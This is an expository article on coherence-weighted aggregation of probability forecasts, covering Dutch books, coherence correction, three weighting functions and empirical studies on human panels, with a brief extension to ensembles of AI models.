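# Weighting AI model outputs by probabilistic coherence to improve ensemble accuracy

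## What is probabilistic coherence, and how does it become a weight?

Coherence weighting combines several probability forecasts into one. Each forecaster, or judge, answers a few logically related questions, and the judges whose answers come closest to obeying the rules of probability get the most weight in the average. Decision scientists developed the method for panels of human experts, but the same arithmetic also applies to an ensemble of several AI models or several samples from one model.

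The baseline is equal weighting, the plain average of all judges' answers. It is simple, requires no information about the judges and has a good record, so it is hard to beat. Most schemes that try to do so by favouring the better judges must first identify them, using either a record of past answers or an extra test. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that coherence weighting requires neither. It needs only two or more logically related answers from each judge, so a user can set the weights before anyone knows how the events turn out.

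### Three judges and one rule

Several candidates are running in an election that only one can win. Event A is a win for Adams and event B is a win for Brown. Three judges each give a probability for A, for B, and for "A or B", meaning that either Adams or Brown wins.

| Judge | P(A) | P(B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sam | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tess | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

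Since Adams and Brown cannot both win, the answers ought to satisfy

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B).

Ruth's separate answers for the two candidates add up to Ruth's answer for the pair. Sam's add up to 0.90, but Sam's answer for the pair is 0.60. Tess errs in the other direction, with separate answers that add up to 0.40 and an answer of 0.85 for the pair. The violation, v, is P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B), which is 0 for Ruth, 0.30 for Sam and −0.45 for Tess.

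The equation is an instance of additivity, one of the axioms of probability. Additivity means that when events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The other axioms are that no probability is negative and that the probabilities of all elementary outcomes sum to one.

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues define coherence this way in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Ruth's probabilities are coherent because they fit a distribution that gives 0.60 to Adams, 0.20 to Brown and 0.20 to everyone else. Sam's three probabilities and Tess's are incoherent because no distribution could produce either set.

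Some coherence conditions are inequalities. Hess and Levine (2024) give a weather example in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. A forecaster who gives probabilities for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" has implicitly given one for "warm or rainy", namely P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy). Coherence requires that number to be at most 1, even if nobody asked about "warm or rainy".

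Coherence is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Sam's 0.50 for Adams is a problem only in combination with the other two numbers. Any measure of incoherence therefore depends on which questions are in the set, and adding questions can reveal more conflicts.

### The bet that cannot lose

In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the classic argument for keeping probabilities coherent. In it, each probability is the price, in dollars, at which the judge will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. Sam's prices are 50 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". A bettor sells Sam one ticket on A and one on B for a total of 90 cents, and buys one ticket on "A or B" from Sam for 60 cents. If Adams or Brown wins, the bettor owes Sam a dollar on one ticket and collects a dollar on another. If anyone else wins, no ticket pays,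 so the bettor keeps 30 cents in every case.

A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is a Dutch book. Reversing the same trades takes 45 cents from Tess. No combination of bets guarantees a profit against Ruth. De Finetti proved the general rule that a judge's probabilities admit no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution could produce them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) stresses the value of having the theorem in both directions, because if no possible combination of bets guarantees a profit against a set of answers, no further test of those answers can show that they are incoherent.

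The size of the best Dutch book also gives a measure of how incoherent the answers are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) define arbitrage profit as the largest gain a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. It is the solution of a linear program:

maximise g, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ g for every world j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the judge's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, negative for a sale. The worlds are the most detailed outcomes the questions distinguish. The election has three: Adams wins, Brown wins, or someone else wins. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 otherwise. The first constraint makes g the bettor's worst-case profit. Without the cap on the stakes, the bettor could make the profit as large as they like by repeating the same bets.

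For Sam, the best stakes are to sell a third of a ticket on A and a third on B, and to buy a third on "A or B". This reduces the 30 cents to 10, so Sam's arbitrage profit is 0.10. Tess's is 0.15 and Ruth's is 0. With this one rule, the profit is a third of the gap, or |v|/3. Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of a stock return. The model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges and 0.8167 to their union, so the gap is about 0.033 and the guaranteed profit is about 0.011.

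Arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the judge's answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single answer. Sam could become coherent by moving each of the three answers by 0.10, but not by moving all of them less than that. This equivalence is old, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof. For fixed stakes, the bettor's profit in the worst world equals the expected profit under the worst probability distribution over worlds, because expected profit is linear in the distribution and so reaches its minimum at a corner, where one world has probability 1. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the bettor chooses stakes after seeing the distribution. The bettor then puts the whole stake on the answer that differs most from the distribution's probability, so the distribution that minimizes the bettor's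 profit is the one that makes this largest gap as small as possible.

### Correcting the answers and scoring the distance

The work on weighting uses a different distance, the ordinary Euclidean one, because the calculation that measures it also repairs the answers. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, took the weather estimates of college students, none of whom was coherent, and searched for the probability distribution nearest to each student's numbers. Osherson and Moshe Vardi later extended the idea to whole panels under the name of the coherent approximation principle. It amounts to a constrained least-squares problem. Given the stated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, find the numbers y₁, …, yₙ that

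minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)², subject to y₁, …, yₙ being coherent.

The solution supplies two things. One is the corrected set y, and replacing p with y is coherence correction, which most papers call coherentization. The other is the incoherence score

ι = √( Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)² ),

the Euclidean distance from what the judge said to the nearest coherent set. A coherent judge scores zero and keeps every answer unchanged.

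Predd and colleagues note that the coherent sets form a closed convex region, so any mixture of two coherent sets is also coherent. Because the region is closed and convex, each incoherent set has exactly one nearest coherent set.

With a single rule there is no need for software. The triples that satisfy P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) = 0 form a plane in three-dimensional space. The direction perpendicular to that plane is (1, 1, −1), which has length √3, so a triple with violation v lies at distance

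ι = |v|/√3.

Subtracting v/3 from P(A) and from P(B) and adding v/3 to P(A or B) moves the answers onto the plane. The correction is split equally because we can't tell from the answers which probability is wrong.

| Judge | v | ι | Corrected P(A), P(B), P(A or B) | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.80 | 0 |
| Sam | 0.30 | 0.173 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Tess | −0.45 | 0.260 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.70 | 0.15 |

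For this rule, ι is always √3 times the arbitrage profit, so the two measures rank judges identically. With several rules at once, the rankings can differ because ι adds up the changes to all the answers, while arbitrage profit depends only on the largest change.

The shortcut fails if it pushes an answer below 0 or above 1. If a judge gave 0.90 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.90 for "A or B", the shortcut would change the last answer to 1.17. The nearest coherent set is 0.55, 0.45 and 1.00, so ι is 0.505 rather than the 0.462 given by the formula. A standard quadratic-programming routine can find the nearest coherent set in such cases.

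Correcting incoherent probabilities is manageable for three or four questions but harder for large sets. A probability distribution over n yes-or-no events can have 2ⁿ entries, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of events grows and the logical relations between them become more complex. Predd and colleagues instead split the questions into small overlapping groups and correct each group in turn, repeating the process until the probabilities settle. This approach can miss conflicts that appear only when all the questions are checked together.

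Collins and colleagues use squared distance throughout their description of coherence weighting, but other distances are possible. Squared distance counts a shift from 0.50 to 0.52 the same as a shift from 0.07 to 0.09, though the second changes the odds much more. Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent set is unique for a wide family of distances. They examine one from information theory, the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes shifts near 0 and 1 more heavily. Suppose one judge gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.50 and 0.54, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.09. Both pairs add up to 1.04 and have the same ι, but the divergence is about four times as large for the second pair.

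### Correcting a whole panel

The coherent approximation principle was meant for panels from the start, partly because it corrects a defect of plain averaging: if one judge is incoherent, the average usually is too. The three judges' raw averages are 0.433, 0.267 and 0.750, and the first two add up to 0.700, which is less than the third.

The other defect can appear even when every judge is coherent. In an example from Predd and colleagues, three judges consider two events, p and q. Alice gives q a probability of 0.20 and says nothing about "p and q". Bob gives "p and q" 0.40 and says nothing about q. Chris gives zero to both q and "p and q". The averages of the answers given are 0.10 for q and 0.20 for "p and q", which is incoherent because a conjunction cannot be likelier than one of its parts.

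If all the judges are coherent and answer the same questions, their average is also coherent. One can therefore correct each judge and then average, or average and then correct. In the election example, both orders give 0.450, 0.283 and 0.733. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that this agreement depends on matching the distance measure used for correction to the kind of average. Squared distance matches the arithmetic mean, while mismatched pairs give answers that depend on the order.

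Weighting takes away this freedom because the weights come from the individual scores, so we have to compute each judge's ι before averaging. The same calculation yields the corrected answers, so Collins and colleagues average those instead of the raw ones. This also means that any gain over the unweighted average of corrected answers must come from the weights, not the correction.

### Three ways to turn a score into a weight

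A weight should fall as ι rises, but probability theory doesn't determine how fast. Collins and colleagues compare three weighting functions and report no consensus on which is best. Each has a tuning parameter β that sets how strongly it penalises incoherence.

| Function | Weight ω of a judge with score ι |
|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−βι) |
| Linear difference | ((max ι − ι) / max ι)^β |
| Rank | (1 / rank)^β |

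Here max ι is the score of the least coherent judge in the group, and the most coherent judge has rank 1. With any weighting function, the group's answer to a question is the weighted average of the corrected answers, Σ ωy / Σ ω.

The exponential weight comes from Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, who wanted a panel's aggregate to lean towards its more credible members. It depends on nothing but the judge's own score. With β = 10, every additional 0.07 of ι cuts the weight roughly in half. That gives Ruth a weight of 1, Sam 0.177 and Tess 0.074, or about 80, 14 and 6 percent of the total. The group's probability that Adams wins is then

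(1 × 0.60 + 0.177 × 0.40 + 0.074 × 0.35) / 1.251 = 0.557.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) introduced the linear difference weight, which places each judge on a scale from the worst score in the group to zero. The least coherent judge always gets a weight of 0, however slight the incoherence. A judge's weight also depends on who else is in the group. At β = 1, Sam's weight is 0.33 and Tess's is 0, but if a fourth judge joined with an ι of 0.50, Sam's weight would rise to 0.65 and Tess's to 0.48, though neither had changed an answer. The formula fails for a single judge, and also for a group in which everyone is coherent, because it then divides by zero.

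The rank weight from *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan et al., 2019) depends only on the order of the scores. At β = 1, Sam gets a weight of one half for ranking second, and would get the same weight for ranking second with almost coherent judgments. Tied judges each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so three judges tied for first each get rank 2.

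At β = 0 every weight is 1, so the judges are weighted equally. As β grows, the most coherent judge's share of the total weight approaches 1 under all three functions, but at very different speeds. For the three judges, the group's P(A) is as follows.

| β | Exponential | Linear difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
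| 100 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

A given β therefore means little unless the function is named. A β of 1 barely changes the exponential average but already gives Tess no weight under the linear difference function. At 10, the linear difference and rank functions give Ruth nearly all the weight. For the exponential function, the effect of β also depends on the length of the questionnaire. Since ι sums squared changes over all the answers, it tends to be larger for thirty questions than for three, so a β that is moderate for three may be severe for thirty.

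### When the weighting pays

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The squared errors for the single question of whether Adams wins are shown below (the weighted row uses the exponential function with β = 10).

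| Method | P(A) | Error if Adams wins | Error if Adams loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers, equal weights | 0.433 | 0.321 | 0.188 |
| Corrected answers, equal weights | 0.450 | 0.303 | 0.203 |
| Corrected answers, coherence weights | 0.557 | 0.196 | 0.310 |

The weighted forecast is much better if Adams wins and much worse if Adams loses, because the weights moved the group towards Ruth, who gave Adams the best chance. With squared error, the weighted forecast of 0.557 has a lower expected error than the unweighted forecast of 0.450 only if the true chance of A is above their midpoint, about 0.503. Moving towards Ruth helps the group if she is nearer the truth than Sam and Tess, but if she is coherent and wrong, it moves the group towards her error, and a larger β moves it further. Finding out which case is more common requires data on real judges.

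Correction has stronger support because it provably lowers the total squared error across the linked answers, whoever wins. It can still raise the error on one of them, as it does here if Adams loses.

### Coherence without knowledge

Some judges give coherent answers because of how they respond rather than what they know, which Collins and colleagues call incidental coherence. For example, a judge who answers 0.5 to every question gives 0.5 to both A and "not A". These add up to 1, so the judge gets a perfect coherence score. This habit is common enough among human forecasters to have a name, the "fifty–fifty blip", which Karvetski and colleagues trace to people using 0.5 to mean that they have no idea.

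The three-question check detects it. Answers of 0.5 for each of A, B and "A or B" violate the rule by 0.5, so ι is 0.289, which is worse than Tess's. At β = 10, the exponential weight drops from 1 to 0.056. Correction changes the answers to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67.

Other habits pass that check, however. A judge who answers 0 to all three questions is perfectly coherent, since the answers amount to certainty that some other candidate will win. Adding "not A" to the list would expose this habit. No single number repeated four times can satisfy both rules, because the pair A and "not A" requires 0.5 and the triple requires 0. The choice of questions therefore matters a good deal, since a set that a lazy strategy can satisfy will give lazy judges as much weight as knowledgeable ones.

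### Neither agreement nor calibration

Two other properties are easy to confuse with coherence, and both are common in discussions of AI forecasts.

Agreement means that different judges, or different samples from one model, give the same answer to the same question. Three judges who all say 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 about the election agree completely, but they are incoherent, and a bettor could take money from each of them. A judge who says 0.10, 0.70 and 0.80 is as coherent as Ruth but disagrees with her about who will probably win. Agreement and coherence are easy to confuse because "self-consistency" in work on language models often refers to agreement among samples. Dragonevskiy notes that training for self-consistency in this sense rewards agreement, not coherence over related claims. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a model repeated 95 percent of its answers exactly across five runs but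 was still incoherent.

A judge is incoherent if it gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to a rewording with the same meaning, because the two sentences describe one event and a bettor can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. If the 0.7 and 0.5 come from two different judges, they are only a difference of opinion.

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they give a probability of 0.7 happen, and likewise for every other probability. Checking calibration requires known outcomes, usually many of them, but checking coherence requires none.

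A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent, and vice versa. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. Half of all days start clear, and 90 percent of those stay dry. The other half start cloudy, and 50 percent of those stay dry. When asked "will it rain?", a forecaster always gives the long-run average, 0.3. When asked "will it stay dry?", the same forecaster looks at the sky first, and says 0.9 on clear mornings and 0.5 on cloudy ones. The forecaster is calibrated, because every one of these numbers matches its frequency. But the two answers are never coherent, because they add up to 1.2 on clear days and 0.8 on cloudy days instead of 1.

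Andrews and Sarkar describe the opposite case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecast is absurd, but it is coherent for any set of events, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome is still a valid distribution. Dragonevskiy found a milder version when training language models to resist Dutch books. In a 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence came with near-total confidence on most questions.

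## Does weighting people by coherence make group forecasts more accurate?

Weighting people by coherence usually makes group forecasts more accurate, but the size of the gain depends on the questions, how researchers ask them and what they compare the weighted forecast with. Collins and colleagues found that giving coherent people more weight cut a group's error by up to 21 percent on one kind of task and up to 38 percent on another. In an experiment with intelligence analysts, it did not reduce the error.

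Producing a coherence-weighted forecast takes three steps: correcting people's answers, averaging them, and giving more coherent people more weight in the average. Each step can reduce error by itself, so comparing the finished forecast with raw individual answers can't show how much of the gain comes from the weighting. Comparing the weighted average with a plain average of the same corrected answers isolates that effect.

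### The early null results

Collins and colleagues recount that early studies by Wright, Ayton and others, published from 1987 to 1994, found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy across several judgment tasks and levels of expertise. Wright's group concluded that a person's coherence might not predict that person's accuracy. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* describes an influential body of research that was also sceptical about whether coherence has much practical value.

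Collins and colleagues think the conclusion was premature, partly because the studies had too few participants. Psychologists usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Meeting that standard for a moderate correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 people. A smaller study will often miss a correlation of that size, so failing to find it is weak evidence that it is absent.

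They also object to how the studies measured coherence. Wright's group scored accuracy by mean squared error, which penalizes both overestimates and underestimates, but scored coherence by mean error, in which the two can cancel. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and a judge's P(A) + P(B) exceeds P(A or B) by 0.30 on one topic and falls short by 0.30 on the next. The mean violation is zero, so the judge appears perfectly coherent, even though a bettor could profit from both sets of answers. Such a measure can hide a correlation even in a large sample.

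These are good reasons to discount the null results, but they don't show that coherence and accuracy are correlated. Collins and colleagues cite later studies as evidence that they are. Tsai and Kirlik found a correlation in forecasts of the 2011 baseball championship. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the top 2 percent of entrants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

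Even a real correlation between coherence and accuracy would not prove that weighting improves group forecasts. A plain average works well because many people's errors partly cancel, and giving some people less weight reduces that benefit. Weighting helps only if the coherent judges are accurate enough to make up for the loss.

### What correction and averaging do on their own

Predd and colleagues analysed five panels that show how much a group can gain without coherence weights. The judges were business students forecasting share prices, other students forecasting economic indicators, basketball enthusiasts forecasting two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners forecasting the local property market and pollution. Each judge gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 that combined two simple events in forms such as "p and q" or "p or not q".

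The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. For "each judge corrected", the researchers corrected each judge's answers separately. For "plain average", they averaged the raw answers of all the judges who assessed the same event. For "joint correction", they pooled the whole panel's answers and corrected them together. The last row is the simple mean of the five panels' scores.

| Panel | Judges | Raw | Each judge corrected | Plain average | Joint correction |
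|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |
| Mean | | 0.267 | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.209 |

On average, correcting each judge separately reduces the score by 13 percent, plain averaging reduces it by 16 percent, and joint correction reduces it by 22 percent. Averaging alone therefore achieves much of the joint method's gain. Joint correction improves the score by about 7 percent compared with plain averaging.

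The raw answers were poor. In the stock and Houston panels, they scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question. The stock panel was also the only one in which correcting each judge's answers worked better than averaging answers across judges. Its questions drew on 30 simple events instead of 10, so fewer judges probably answered each question, leaving fewer answers to average.

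Correction is certain to lower total squared error, so the Brier scores could measure only the size of the improvement. Predd and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the slope, which correction is not guaranteed to improve. The slope is the average probability a judge gave to events that happened minus the average probability given to events that did not. Individual correction raised the slope in all five panels (from 0.129 to 0.210 in the Houston panel), so it also made the forecasts better at separating true events from false ones. Joint correction had a lower slope than individual correction in four of the five panels, even though its Brier scores were better. Pooling pulls probabilities towards the middle, which protects against large errors but makes the forecasts less decisive.

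In many real panels, experts decline to answer some questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) extended the work to such panels. Collins and colleagues cite the paper as the first demonstration that coherence-weighted aggregation improves group accuracy, on sports and economic forecasts. But the earlier panels' forecasts covered the same kinds of events and improved substantially without weights, so we can't tell from an improvement on such questions how much the weights contributed.

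### The first tests of the weights

In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues tested weighting on nearly half a million probability estimates for the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 judges who gave roughly 30 each. They tried two measures of a judge's credibility, one of them based on incoherence, and compared the results with unweighted correction of the same forecasts. Both the weighted and unweighted methods corrected and pooled the forecasts, so the difference in accuracy came from the weights. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate and took about as long to compute.

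That is good evidence that the weights helped, but with so many estimates even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant. The forecasts also all concerned one election. A candidate who does better than expected in one state usually does so in others, so half a million estimates provide far fewer than half a million independent tests.

The most influential dataset in this literature is much smaller and concerns general knowledge. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues had 58 psychology undergraduates judge 60 topics. For each topic, a student gave the probability that each of four statements was true. One set was:

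- Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon.
- The first man on the moon was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

The researchers used the extra answers to correct each student's probabilities and to weight the students, and together these steps improved on the plain average by up to 30 percent. Correction accounted for part of the improvement, and weighting added substantially to it.

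The researchers tried several versions of the incoherence score. The best one used only the additivity rule, under which the Armstrong and Aldrin answers must add up to the "either" answer. It ignored the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, which students could satisfy by answering 0.5 to both. The researchers could tell which rule made the weights work best only because they already had the correct answers.

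Making four judgments per topic is a lot of work if the user needs only one. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, tested a lighter version that required two additional judgments per question, used only to measure coherence.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reported a more qualified result. Fan and colleagues asked some questions directly ("How likely is A?") and others by the ratio method, in which people compare how likely events are and the researcher calculates probabilities from their answers. For example, if exactly one of A and B must happen and a judge thinks A is three times as likely as B, the implied probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The questions included forecasts and events with known probabilities.

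Correction improved accuracy in every case. Weighting could improve it further, but how much it helped depended on how the researchers asked the questions and computed the weights. Weighting also helped more on the questions used to compute the weights than on unrelated test questions, so measuring a panel's coherence once and reusing the weights on new questions may bring a smaller benefit.

### Intelligence analysts

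The least favourable result comes from an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts. They read about a fictional region where four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They also read how common twelve attributes, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe. After learning one captured person's attributes, they judged the probability that this person belonged to each tribe.

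The experiment mainly tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that many intelligence agencies teach. The analyst draws up a grid of hypotheses and evidence, marks where the evidence conflicts with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest and mildest conflicts. Half of the analysts used the technique. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 among analysts who used the technique and 1.54 among those who didn't.

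The researchers computed the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and assumed that the attributes were independent within each tribe. They scored the analysts by mean absolute error, the average gap between a stated probability and the correct one.

| Stage | Mean absolute error | Reduction from raw answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raw answers | 0.23 | – |
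| Individual corrected answers | 0.15 | 35% |
| Plain average of all 50 analysts' corrected answers | 0.09 | 61% |

Coherence weighting came after both of these steps and did slightly worse than the plain average. The researchers used a moderately strong exponential weight (β = 5) and reported that the result did not depend on the exact β. Lazy answers are unlikely to be the cause, because an analyst who said 0.5 for all four tribes would have received only 8 percent of a perfectly coherent analyst's weight.

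The researchers also ran the procedure on random numbers. Correction reduced the error of these random answers from 0.33 to 0.21, a cut of 36 percent, which is almost exactly what it achieved for the analysts. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. Correction and averaging can therefore produce large gains even when the judges know nothing. But averaging the real analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the four tribes from least to most likely, and averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts as a group had some knowledge.

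The correction method also made a small difference. Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their total gave an error of 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the usual least-squares correction. The test used only one set of four correct probabilities, which is too little evidence to prefer either method in general.

Collins and colleagues list this experiment among those that extended coherence weighting to tasks based on Bayes' theorem, but the weights provided no benefit. The researchers suspected that this was because the task gave every analyst all the relevant information, leaving little difference in knowledge for the weights to reflect.

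In a follow-up, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with a technique that takes the analyst through Bayes' theorem in separate steps. Neither technique made the judgments more accurate, and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses made them less coherent. As in the earlier study, correcting and averaging the judgments afterwards produced large gains in accuracy. According to Collins and colleagues, coherence weighting did best in that experiment for small pools of mostly coherent judges.

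### Thousands of simulated groups

The most thorough study of the weights is by Collins and colleagues themselves, who reanalyzed two existing datasets. One contains the 58 students' answers. The other, from Wu and colleagues, has 2,858 participants and uses a task based on Bayes' theorem.

For the students' data, the researchers first corrected everyone's answers so that every method would start from the same numbers. A computer then built a group of 100 by drawing students at random, one at a time, from the full list, so the same student could appear more than once. After each draw, it calculated the group's error with equal weights and with 18 weighting schemes. The schemes covered every combination of three functions (exponential, linear difference and rank), three β values (1, 10 and 100) and two kinds of incoherence score. The researchers repeated the process 1,000 times for each of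 the students' two experiments.

This technique, called bootstrapping, lets researchers estimate how groups of many sizes would perform without recruiting new people, but it can't show how a different set of students would have answered. Nearly all the standard errors in the analysis were below 0.001, but they are small because the computer simulated so many groups, and they don't reflect the uncertainty from having only 58 real people.

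Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error. When the truth is 0 or 1, all the answers lie on the same side of it, so plain averaging leaves this error unchanged. For example, suppose a statement is true, and three students give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.4. Their average answer is 0.6, and its error is also 0.4. Since every method started from the same corrected answers, all of the improvement comes from the weights.

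The largest improvement, 21.4 percent, came from groups of 100 and the rank function with β = 100, when each student's weight on a topic was based on their coherence on that topic. At that setting, a student ranked second gets practically no weight, so the group's answer is the average answer of whoever ties for most coherent.

The 21.4 percent result is a best case. It is the highest of 3,600, because the researchers tried 18 schemes at 100 group sizes in two experiments. A user would have to choose a scheme before seeing the answers and should expect less. The group size is also artificial. Each experiment had about 30 students, so a simulated group of 100 contains each student more than three times on average and includes any given student about 97 percent of the time. The group therefore almost always includes the most coherent person in the experiment.

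Mean absolute error also favours extreme answers. Someone who thinks a statement is 70 percent likely to be true can expect an error of 0.42 if they answer 0.7, but only 0.30 if they answer 1. Under the Brier score, 0.7 is the better answer, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30 for answering 1. Collins and colleagues observe that strong weights often moved the group to answers that were both coherent and certain, so some of the 21.4 percent gain may come from the way error was measured. That can't explain all of it, because the original analysis of the same students used the Brier score and also found a large gain.

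Smaller and more typical groups benefited too. When weights were based on the topic in question, every weighting scheme beat equal weighting on average in groups of more than two judges. Most of the improvement came at small group sizes, and adding judges beyond about ten made almost no difference. Equal weighting was a weak baseline, however, because its accuracy on this measure does not improve as groups grow.

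Larger values of β reduced the average error, with most of the reduction occurring as β rose from 1 to 10. They also slightly reduced the share of simulated groups that did better than equal weighting. In most groups the most coherent students were right, so trusting them completely reduced the error. In a few, the most coherent student was certain and wrong, which made the group's error very large. A user who cares more about avoiding an occasional very large error than about the average result may prefer a smaller β.

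### Asking related questions far apart

The 58 students had taken part in two experiments that differed in the order of the questions. In the spaced condition, 30 students judged one statement from every topic before returning to the first topic, so about 60 judgments separated one statement about the moon landing from the next. In the grouped condition, 28 students judged all four statements on a topic in a row.

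The weights worked better when related questions were spaced apart than when they were grouped together. Grouping probably does make people more coherent, because they can more easily check one answer against another.

| | Spaced | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of two-person groups that the weights improved | over 82% | over 59% |
| Group size at which the weights improved every simulated group | 11 | 27 |

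The figures hold for every weighting scheme that used the topic's own answers. The average reduction in error was also larger in the spaced condition. A student who sees all four statements together may make the numbers add up without knowing who landed on the moon. After 60 other judgments, being coherent is much easier for a student who knows the answer. But the two experiments used different students, with about 30 in each, so some of the difference could come from the students rather than the order.

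This result means that questionnaire designers face a tradeoff. Grouping related questions helps people give coherent answers, but spacing them apart makes coherence a better indicator of who knows the subject. At least for factual questions, Collins and colleagues suggest spacing the questions and accepting more incoherence to get better weights, since incoherent answers can be corrected afterwards.

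### Coherent on this question, or coherent in general?

A judge's incoherence score can be based on their answers to the question being forecast and related questions (a same-set score), or on their answers to other questions (an other-set score). Collins and colleagues call these scores endogenous and exogenous. For the moon landing, a student's same-set score uses only the statements about Armstrong and Aldrin, while the other-set score is the student's average incoherence on the other 59 topics.

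The two scores test different ideas. If coherence is a sign that someone is a better judge in general, then their coherence on 59 topics should predict their accuracy on the sixtieth very well, because an average over so many topics is much less noisy than a single measurement. If coherence instead shows that a person knows the answer on a particular topic, their coherence on the other topics should not help much in predicting their accuracy on that one.

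On the general-knowledge questions, other-set scores did much worse. In the spaced condition they reduced the average error, but erratically. With strong weights, results improved as groups grew to about five judges, fluctuated between five and 20, and then improved again. In the grouped condition the average error hardly changed. Other-set weights still beat equal weights in most simulated groups, apart from some of the smallest, so Collins and colleagues conclude that a user has little to gain by using them but little to lose.

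Fan and colleagues' finding that the weights worked less well on unrelated questions supports this result. Together, the two studies are evidence against treating coherence as a general measure of good judgment. Each important question therefore needs its own set of related questions, which takes more work than giving a panel one coherence test at the start.

### When the rules of probability supply the answer

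In the second dataset, coherence and accuracy are much more closely connected. Participants read about Turtle Island, home to two species of turtle that look identical but carry certain forms of a gene at different rates. Half of the participants were told how common each species was and how common each gene form was within each species. They then had to judge how common each gene form was overall, and how likely a turtle with a given form was to belong to a given species. The other half did the reverse, judging the first set of probabilities from the second.

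The correct answers follow from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 60 percent of the turtles belong to species B, that 80 percent of species B carry gene form E, and that 30 percent of the other species carry it. Then the share of all turtles with form E is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60,

and the probability that a turtle with form E belongs to species B is

0.60 × 0.80 / 0.60 = 0.80.

Being able to do this arithmetic makes someone both coherent and accurate. The rules relating conditional and unconditional probabilities involve multiplication and division, so finding the nearest coherent answers is harder than for additive rules. Collins and colleagues made the problem manageable by correcting the two kinds of probability separately.

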